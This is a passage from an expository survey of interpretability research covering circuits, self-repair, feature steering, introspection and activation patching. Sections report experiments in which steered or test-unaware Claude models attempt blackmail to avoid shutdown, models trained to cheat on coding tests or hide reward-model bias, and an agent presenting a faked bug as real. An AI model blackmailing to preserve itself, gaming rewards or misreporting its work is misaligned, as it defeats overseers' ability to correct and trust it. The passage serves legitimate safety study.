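*Do I Know This Entity?* supports the general picture. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes for unknown ones.

The circuit also suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active. Switching them on suppressed the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features and made the model invent a paper. Activating them more strongly increased the effect.

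When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. This time, several known-answer features were weakly active without any intervention. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually refused to answer.

The model seems to use familiarity with a name as a sign that it knows the answer. It had learned enough about Karpathy to switch off the default, but not enough to name one of his papers. This explains errors about familiar subjects better than it explains errors where a model has learned something false. The evidence for a natural hallucination also comes from a single traced case, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

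### Inhibition in image classifiers

A feature at zero may have received no input, or it may have received strong excitation and even stronger inhibition. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studies the second case in image classifiers by finding images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. Without its negative weights, the feature would wrongly activate on these images. Unlike Szymanski and colleagues' pictures of what keeps a neuron off, this method picks out cases where the neuron would otherwise be on.

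But a negative weight doesn't always mean "not". The same study examines how inhibitory weights help with superposition, where a negative weight can cancel the interference between two overlapping features. A researcher who reads that weight as a logical rule would wrongly conclude that the two concepts contradict each other, when the weight only corrects for the network's lack of space to represent them separately.

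Some networks also have inhibition built in. *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) describes a normalisation layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, in which strong responses from one filter inhibit weaker responses from others nearby. It also describes push-pull layers, which copy a form of inhibition found in the visual cortex. This competition can weaken a filter's response regardless of what the two filters represent. In a language model, rescaling after a feature is strongly activated can have a similar effect. A good control is therefore to switch on an unrelated feature at the same strength and check that it does not suppress the target too.

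### Backups and counterweights

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers remove these heads, backup name movers do more of the copying, and the model keeps much of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of the two groups as inputs to an OR gate.

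This makes backups hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared rankings of 141 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, leaving out the three main name movers. It scored each ranking on how well it picked out eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60, while ranking them by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94.

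This kind of compensation, called self-repair, is common. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that after they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation usually still reveals the original component but makes it look much less important than it is.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

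self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score, or logit, after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Over a million tokens, self-repair occurred in many heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

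Several mechanisms produce this result, and only some of them resemble an OR gate:

- Backup heads attend more to the right name once the name movers are gone.
- Negative heads, which normally lower the score of the word that the model is about to predict, attend to it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) separates these heads from the backups.
- Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final rescaling step enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this.

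How much each kind of component contributes to the repair depends on how much a researcher removes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the answer in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. With ten heads ablated, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components other than the ablated and negative heads. With twenty or more heads ablated, these other components contributed at least twice as much as the negative heads.

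Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a fixed link that was there all along. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these neurons gradually. A dose of λ = 1 is a neuron's normal value, λ = −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and λ = 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later unit to the verdict was close to a straight line:

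E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight that opposes the core neurons. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. The unit contributes −0.3 in the normal run, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.7 after a full swap. If an experiment measured only the first and last values, the unit would look like a backup that starts compensating after the swap, although it follows the same rule throughout.

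Sixty-eight of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small's name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues present this as the explanation of self-repair in general, which goes further than their evidence. They chose the directions in the four large models because the directions' outputs involve words for truth or falsity, and three of the ten heads in the name task did not fit. But their method can distinguish a true backup from a counterweight by testing intermediate strengths, which a single ablation can't do. A true backup should stay flat until the main signal is nearly gone and then rise, while a counterweight changes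 steadily from the start.

### Looking for gates in whole circuits

Testing one suspected gate is easier than finding all the gates in a model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, search for circuits, meaning the subset of a network's connections that performs a given task. They run each search twice, with noising and with denoising, and compare the connections that each finds:

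| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER (the inputs add up) |

One test of the AND, OR and ADDER labels, on GPT-2 small's name task, removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR, removing one did little damage. For ADDER, removing two did much more damage than removing one. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which fits the idea that these components back each other up, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

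Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to identify only one branch of an OR gate. The branch they identify can depend on the order of the search or on random starting values, so two runs can produce different maps of the same network. Combining noising with denoising reduced this variation.

The method does not reliably show how common each gate is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of the three gates, while another found many more ADDERs. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDERs are mislabeled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits about the same size as a practical convention. They acknowledge that their fuller circuits reproduced the model's output no better than the usual ones, so the main benefit is a clearer account of the logic.

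Some networks may contain few gates of a given type. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested groups of three features in a network trained on data from individual cells. In 94.1% of 5,000 measured cases, a group's combined effect on a later feature was smaller than the sum of the three features' separate effects. It was larger in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the network has no gates that need several of these features at once.

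Whether that follows depends on the direction of the intervention. If the features were switched on, an AND gate would make the combined effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, so the absence of a larger effect is evidence against one. If they were ablated, an AND gate would make the combined effect smaller than the sum, because removing any one input already turns the gate off. The table of strict gates above shows the same reversal. A count of redundant effects therefore can't rule out AND gates unless we know whether the features were switched on or ablated.

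Attribution graphs offer another way to recover logical relations, through patterns that recur across prompts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw one feature influence another both directly and through an intermediate feature. Biologists call this pattern a feedforward loop, and it is coherent if both paths push the second feature up or both push it down. For example, the Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through the Texas features. Similarly, the known-answer features suppress "can't answer" directly and also suppress the unfamiliar-name features that promote it.

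Loops with the same shape can act as an OR gate, where either route alone is enough to activate the target, or an AND gate, where the target needs both. An attribution graph shows how much each route contributed on one prompt, and those contributions could look the same for both gates. To tell the gates apart, a researcher has to block each route separately and then both together.

Lindsey and colleagues also noticed late-layer features that are active just before a certain word but make that word less likely, such as one that suppresses "Austin" when it is the likely answer. They suspect these features regulate the model's confidence. If so, their negative links to the answer do not reflect evidence against it.

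### Why a gate may not hold elsewhere

Real features vary in strength, and this can change which gate an experiment finds. The AND unit, ReLU(a + b − 1.5), outputs 0.5 when a is 2 and b is 0, so one input is enough to activate it. The strong pushes that researchers often use can thus make an AND relation look like an OR. Weak inputs can make an OR relation look like an AND. At a strength of 0.4, neither input activates the OR unit alone, but together they do.

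The rest of the prompt can have the same effect as a change in strength. If another active feature adds 1 to the score of the AND unit, it becomes

ReLU(a + b + 1 − 1.5) = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

which is the OR unit. The weights haven't changed, but a truth table from the first prompt would be wrong on the second.

Even switching a neuron off can do more than remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. In Ahmad and colleagues' units, setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, but setting it to 0 is a dose of −2. Ablating this neuron therefore pushes it past its normal value for "false", into a range where the straight line may no longer hold.

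Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of why the two directions of patching disagree. Let Y be the output, and let M be the component under study. The interaction between M and the rest of the network is

INT = Y(both clean) − Y(only M clean) − Y(only the rest clean) + Y(neither clean)

They proved that the effect measured by noising equals the effect measured by denoising plus this interaction. For a strict AND gate, denoising gives 0 and noising gives 1, so the interaction is 1. For a strict OR gate, the interaction is −1, and for a sum it is 0.

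The sign of the interaction identifies the gate only for strict gates. The ReLU version of OR has an interaction of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, the same as the AND unit. The researcher has to choose whether to record how active the later feature is or only whether it is active, and this choice can change the answer.

The size of the interaction also depends on the prompts. It tends to shrink when the clean and corrupted activations are close, and it vanishes if the later layers respond linearly. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed by a single word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was only 0.15. A small difference between prompts can therefore hide a gate by making its effects look additive, while a large one can push the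 network into states it rarely enters.

Adding up individual effects can also give the wrong total for a group. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by 3.68 logits. Ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task lowered it more.

There are far too many combinations of features to solve this by testing them all. In the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, the 235 or so active features on a token form about 27,500 pairs and 2.1 million groups of three. A full truth table would have 2²³⁵ rows, or about 5 × 10⁷⁰, even if each feature could only be on or off. Pairing each active feature with each inactive one gives another 7 billion pairs.

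Shortlisting features by their individual effects doesn't solve this, because a feature can look irrelevant when tested alone if it is an input to an AND gate and is switched on, or if it is a backup and is removed. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, researchers found the backup name movers only by using a hypothesis about what the heads did to search through combinations.

In practice, researchers can test a gate that they already suspect. For two inputs, this takes four runs at each strength, repeated over several strengths and prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard for whole circuits, in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the result holds on new examples. The known-entity circuit meets part of this standard, since interventions in both directions changed the model's answers. Its truth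 table is incomplete because the attempt to make the model refuse the Jordan question failed.

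## What can switching on features reveal that a model does not say?

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gets 24.5% of a set of school maths problems right when prompted for a direct answer, and 79.3% when prompted to reason step by step. The weights are the same both times, so a wrong direct answer doesn't mean the model can't solve the problem. A model may also have tendencies it rarely acts on and internal states it never mentions. Researchers switch on features to look for these hidden abilities, tendencies and states.

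Switching on a feature adds a vector that carries information of its own. If the model then behaves in a new way, the intervention may have revealed something already in the model, or it may have supplied it. The first is more likely if the model uses the same direction in other circumstances without intervention, or if the added vector is too simple to contain the new behavior.

### Step-by-step reasoning from one feature

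He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that start a model reasoning in steps. They gave each model 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, the same set of school maths problems, once with each kind of prompt. For every SAE feature k, they compared the average activity μ_k at the point where the model begins its answer:

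Δz_k = μ_k(step by step) − μ_k(direct)

They kept the features with the largest differences, steered with each one alone, and selected those that improved the answers. On new problems they used the direct prompt and raised the selected feature's encoder score p_k at the first step of the answer only:

p_k ← p_k + α · E|p_k|

The average E|p_k| scales the push to the feature's usual range. Because the push is added to the score instead of multiplying the coefficient, it can switch on an inactive feature.

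| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with feature raised | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

Switching on the feature at the start of an answer made the models write out their working. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 for the step-by-step prompt. This single change can't contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the model must be doing the arithmetic itself. Ordinary requests to reason also activate the feature. This is therefore a good example of revealing an ability the model already has, although a prompt reveals it too.

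It is less clear whether such features take part in the reasoning itself. He and colleagues subtracted 25 of them from Qwen3-4B while it worked step by step, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. A length limit may explain part of that fall. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests a cap of about 512. The GSM8K answers with the features removed averaged 479 tokens, so many may have been cut off. A set of logic puzzles with longer answers provides better evidence, because removing the features shortened the average answer and accuracy still fell from 98.8% to 62.8%.

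Steering brought little or no gain on GPQA. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning, but their results are not enough to confirm or rule this out. The step-by-step prompt lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GPQA from 41.9% to 19.7%. This is worse than guessing among four options and again appears to result from truncated answers.

### Reasoning, or the words that go with it?

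Text that contains reasoning also contains many phrases like "wait" and "let's break down". A feature that separates it from other text may therefore respond only to the phrases. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text. This alone made 45% to 90% of the features more active.

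Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples for the features that passed. Some contained no reasoning but activated the feature to more than half its maximum. Others paraphrased reasoning without changing its meaning, yet brought the feature below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 features examined this way counted as a genuine reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour such cues. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is

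h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is a random mixture of n other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. If the tool penalises the size of its coefficients with weight λ, it recovers the cue at strength a − λ/2. The share of the varied part's squared length that survives is at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

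Suppose a = b and λ = 0.2b. The cue keeps 90% of its strength however large n is. The varied part keeps at most 48% of its squared length when n is 100, and at most 5% when n is 400. The dictionary can therefore have a clear feature for "wait" but capture very little of the varied part.

A feature that represents only the word "wait" could change how a model reasons. Steering with it makes the model more likely to write "wait", and the model then continues as it usually does after that word, perhaps by checking its work. So if steering with a feature changes a model's reasoning, that is weak evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

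He et al. partially answer this objection. They wrote a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore", but without calculating anything. This prompt activated their feature less than the direct prompt did, while "Solve carefully" and "Explain how" activated it strongly. They also measured the feature before the model had written any reasoning words. The feature therefore doesn't just detect those words, but it could still represent something as simple as "a worked solution comes next". Its activity peaks early in the answer and fades quickly, which fits a starting signal better than part of the calculation.

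Ma and colleagues' own steering test found no gains. When they steered three features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on competition maths stayed at 26.7% for one and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the other two. This doesn't contradict the GSM8K results, because Ma and colleagues chose features for separating two kinds of text and pushed each by twice its maximum activation, but it does show how much the selection rule matters. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, chose features by their activity around words associated with reasoning, which is open to the same objection. Amplifying those features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer.

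### Steering with help from a second model

A base model is trained only to continue text. Further training to write long chains of reasoning turns it into a thinking model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that the base model already has most of the reasoning skills and that the further training mainly teaches it when to use them.

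They sorted the sentences in thinking models' reasoning into a small number of categories, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each. They also trained a general vector on randomly chosen reasoning. The base model then wrote the answer while a thinking model read along. At each token, the thinking model's activations determined which category vector to add. Ablations on MATH500, a set of competition problems, show where the gain comes from when Qwen2.5-32B is the base model and QwQ-32B the thinking model:

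| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector and trained vectors, with the category chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full method | 84.4% |
| Thinking model alone | 86.4% |

The full method closes 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of the tokens. But 13.4 of the 21 points come from the general vector, which Venhoff and colleagues found captures mostly style, such as more self-contained and instructive explanations. Choosing the right category vector at the right time adds about seven points.

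Some of those seven may come from the thinking model's own knowledge, because that model influences which vector to add, and the method tries several strengths and keeps the token that the thinking model finds most likely. Venhoff and colleagues reply that 15 vectors can't hold the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true, but the choices of vector and strength also carry information. The method also helped a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, much less. Its score on MATH500 rose only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while its thinking counterpart scored 79.8%. The evidence that base models already know how to reason is therefore decent for the larger models and poor for this one.

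### "Desperation" and a test scenario

Tendencies are harder to study than abilities because there is no correct answer to check against. Goel and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5 in a test scenario where it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing the person responsible. Haiku generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. The researchers then steered it with several features related to desperation. These features looked alike in the texts that activated them and the words they promoted.

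Only one of the features made the model attempt blackmail. Its downstream connections led to features about experiencing and acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. The researchers had used these connections to predict which feature would steer the model. The result suggests that Haiku represents being desperate separately from desperation as a topic, and that the first can affect what it does. The post is a preliminary note on a single scenario.

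It is unclear whether the experiment revealed a tendency or created one. The researchers introduced the desperation by steering, but steering doesn't change the weights, so the link from acting on desperation to blackmail must already have been in them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 read a similar scenario. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments that mark a situation as artificial, and added no motive. The share of responses in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180.

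Awareness of the test had apparently been suppressing the behaviour in some runs, much as a familiar name suppresses "can't answer". This is better evidence of an existing tendency than the desperation experiment provides. However, the model still declined in more than 90% of runs, usually on ethical grounds. The intervention also leaves the model reading a contrived story, with less ability to notice that it is contrived, rather than recreating a real emergency. Directions for words like "experiment" presumably have other uses too.

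### Why steering can't tell you how likely a behaviour is

The probability of a behaviour B in normal use depends on two things:

P(B) = Σ P(B | s) · P(s)

The sum runs over the internal states s that the model enters by itself. A steering experiment puts the model in one state and measures P(B | s), but not P(s), which is how often the model enters that state by itself. Suppose steering produces blackmail in 40% of runs. If the model enters an equivalent state in one conversation in a million, that state accounts for 0.4 cases per million conversations, or none if the model never enters it.

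The steered state may also have no natural equivalent. If a model became desperate without steering, something in the text would have caused it, and that would also activate other features, including some that favour refusal. Steering raises only one feature, often to a strength it never reaches naturally.

A behaviour may be likely even if switching on a feature fails to produce it. The behaviour may need two features at once, as in an AND gate, or depend on a feature that nobody tried.

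To better estimate how the model behaves in normal use, a researcher can record how active the feature becomes over a large sample of real conversations and keep the steering within that range. She should also look at what the model does in the conversations where the feature is naturally most active. If it behaves well there, the steered result is weak evidence about normal use.

### Signs of hidden aims

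The workspace study also applied the J-lens to two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to have bad aims. One had learned to cheat on coding tests and misbehaved more widely as a result. The other had learned to cater to the biases of the systems that scored it during training, and to hide this from users.

On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the first model's answers, but almost none in a comparison model. It showed no such signal on requests unrelated to coding. In the second model, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". These words never appeared in its comparison model, and the logit lens did not show them.

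These results come from reading the models without intervening on them, so they can't show that the concepts affect what the models do. In the first model, the words were already prominent after it had trained on documents describing the cheating, before any of the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. At that stage, the lens may have been picking up what the model had read about instead of anything it aimed to do. The researchers also knew what each model was hiding, while an auditor who didn't know would have to notice "reward" among many unremarkable words.

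A training experiment in the same study links such concepts to behavior. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions on tasks in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score, where 0 is full admission and 1 is presenting the fake as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the original model's score stayed at 0.25. So the training supplied concepts that the model used without mentioning them.

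The lens can also show an objection that is missing from the model's answer. When the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's answer with the option it preferred less, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

### Asking the model what it notices

Asking a model directly about what its answers leave out may not help, because it can describe its inner states convincingly just by imitating the way people talk about theirs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, addresses this by injecting a known concept into the model and testing whether the model can report it. Because the researcher chose the concept, the report can be checked against a correct answer.

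Lindsey made a vector for a word by recording the activations for "Tell me about" followed by that word and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. When the vector was injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

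A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, and found that they didn't on unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

Most trials failed, some in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful answers often included descriptions of how the thought felt that the experiment can't confirm.

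*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, published in March 2026, argues that the models detect that something unusual has happened without reliably knowing what. When a model names the concept correctly, the paper attributes this to the steering itself, since a model pushed towards "bread" tends to talk about bread. Some of Lindsey's results fit this account. Reversed concept vectors triggered detection about as well as the originals, and the words the model then named followed no visible pattern.

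*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the two abilities in Gemma-3-27B to largely separate mechanisms. For detection, features just after the injected layer respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features that make the model answer no. The "can't answer" circuit has the same arrangement. The base model lacks the detection circuit and claimed an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

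Gemma often detected more than it reported. Removing the direction that mediates refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a direction does not train the model to detect injections, so the signal was probably there already. The share of cases where Gemma both detected an injection and named the concept rose only from 4.6% to 24.1%. A vector trained for the task raised detection more, by 75 percentage points, but the vector could have supplied part of the ability.

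In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document that argued AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of about 3.2.

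In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the strongest objection to calling any of this introspection. An injected thought makes the model's state unusual, so a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported an injected thought here too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was responsible, they failed to distinguish a prompted concept from an injected one.

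Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. A model might also sense its own state accurately without knowing what caused it. Still, their result suggests that a "yes" is some evidence that the model's state is unusual, but much weaker evidence that the model has examined that state.

### Which part of a concept reaches the answer?

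The workspace study tested naming more directly. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

They then asked which part of a concept's representation the answer depends on. They built a concept vector in the same way as Lindsey and split it into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. After rescaling all the changes to the same size, they counted how often a swap brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers:

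| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

The 88% is close to what we should expect, because the answer here is the word that the J-lens vector promotes, which was not the case in the swaps of intermediate concepts. The 5% is more informative. Most of what the model represents about rugby does almost nothing to make it name rugby, and the effect fell to zero when the researchers also held the J-space coordinates at their original values. A model's report about itself may therefore draw on only a small part of its state.

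The same study traced the source of one false report. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model was most likely to name "elephant", although they had injected nothing. The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question. Injecting "lightning" at that stage made the model name lightning instead, and only at the point in the answer where it had to name the concept. So a report can be wrong about an injection and still reflect something in the model's state. This version of the experiment tests only how the model names a concept, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection.

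### Translating activations into sentences

A second model can also describe an activation, so the description does not depend on whether the first model will report it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The training tasks included working out a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), answering classification questions and predicting the surrounding text. Such oracles have recovered secret information that researchers had trained into a model. A natural language autoencoder needs no question. It turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

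Oracles and autoencoders can both express what the J-lens can't, such as a phrase or a relation between two concepts, but they can also produce false details. An oracle has learned to give plausible answers, so when the activation holds too little information, it can add details that usually accompany the information that is there. An autoencoder is trained to produce text that helps to rebuild the activation, and a false detail may not reduce its reward.

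*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave both kinds of tool the same activations and found that their descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. Other models then used the descriptions to pick out the true account of what the monitored model was doing. They did somewhat worse with the oracle's answers than with the autoencoder's, though the oracle answered only one generic request, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Each tool could have correctly described a different part of the activation, so the low overlap doesn't prove that either invented anything.

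Switching on features can help test whether a tool correctly names the concepts inside a model. A researcher can inject a known concept to see whether the tool names it, then run the tool without the injection to see how often it names that concept anyway. When the tool reports an unexpected concept, the researcher can remove or swap the matching direction in the original model. If the model's behaviour changes as the tool's description implies, the tool probably found something the model uses. If nothing changes, the concept may not have been there, the model may not have been using it, or the direction may have been a poor match for it.

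## When does the right answer come from the wrong pathway?

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher predicts how the answer should change if the network works as she thinks, changes something inside it, and counts a matching answer as support. But the answer may match only because the intervention activated a dormant pathway, which natural inputs never use.

### A patch along a diagonal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a simple picture of how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose the state at some site is a pair (x, y), and later layers read only y. On natural inputs, x varies with some property of the text, while y is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected, because changing it does not affect the output, and y dormant, because it could change the output but never varies on natural inputs.

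One input gives the state (2, 0) and another gives (−2, 0). If the researcher copies the whole second state into the first run, y is still 0 and the output stays the same. She would rightly conclude that the site plays no part in the answer. Now suppose she copies only the component along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. That component is √2 in the first state and −√2 in the second, so the patched state is

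(2, 0) + (−√2 − √2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −2)

The value of y has gone from 0 to −2, and the output changes.

Patching along x or y alone could not have done this, because nothing downstream uses x, and patching y only replaces a 0 with a 0. Patching along the diagonal adds part of the difference in x to y. If v makes an angle α with the x-axis, y changes by the difference in x times cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search such as DAS may well return a mixture like this when no better direction is available.

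The patched state is a normal size, 2 units from the origin like both of the originals. The patch moved the state about 2.8 units, less than the 4 units between the originals. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that copying along one direction never moves a state further than copying all of it, so a patch can switch on a dormant pathway while the state stays at its natural scale.

Patching the wrong pathway can even produce exactly the right output. Another toy network from Makelov and colleagues takes an input x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The second is always 0, so the network returns x, and the third unit carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the diagonal of the first two units turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the signal in the third unit would also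 give 5, but this patch leaves that unit at 1.

### The name-position signal in GPT-2

This can happen in many ways in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. Those dimensions can still vary with the model's input, because the neurons' activations are computed from the residual stream.

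Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the name task, where GPT-2 has to finish a sentence about Mary and John with the name that has appeared only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use it to attend to the other name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between them, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to search that MLP for a single direction that carries the position signal, and did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. The aim was to remove more than 100%, which means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

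| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

(In the residual stream, where no direction is strictly disconnected, they used the part that the three main name movers don't read in deciding where to attend.)

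In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminates most of the effect, as with the diagonal. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part hardly matters. The residual-stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for a random pair. So DAS found a faithful direction in the residual stream and a dubious one in the MLP, and we couldn't have told them apart from the changed preference alone.

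In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, adding only the change in its output to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so whether such a direction exists seems to depend on where the layer sits rather than on what it does. Makelov and colleagues expect to find one in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

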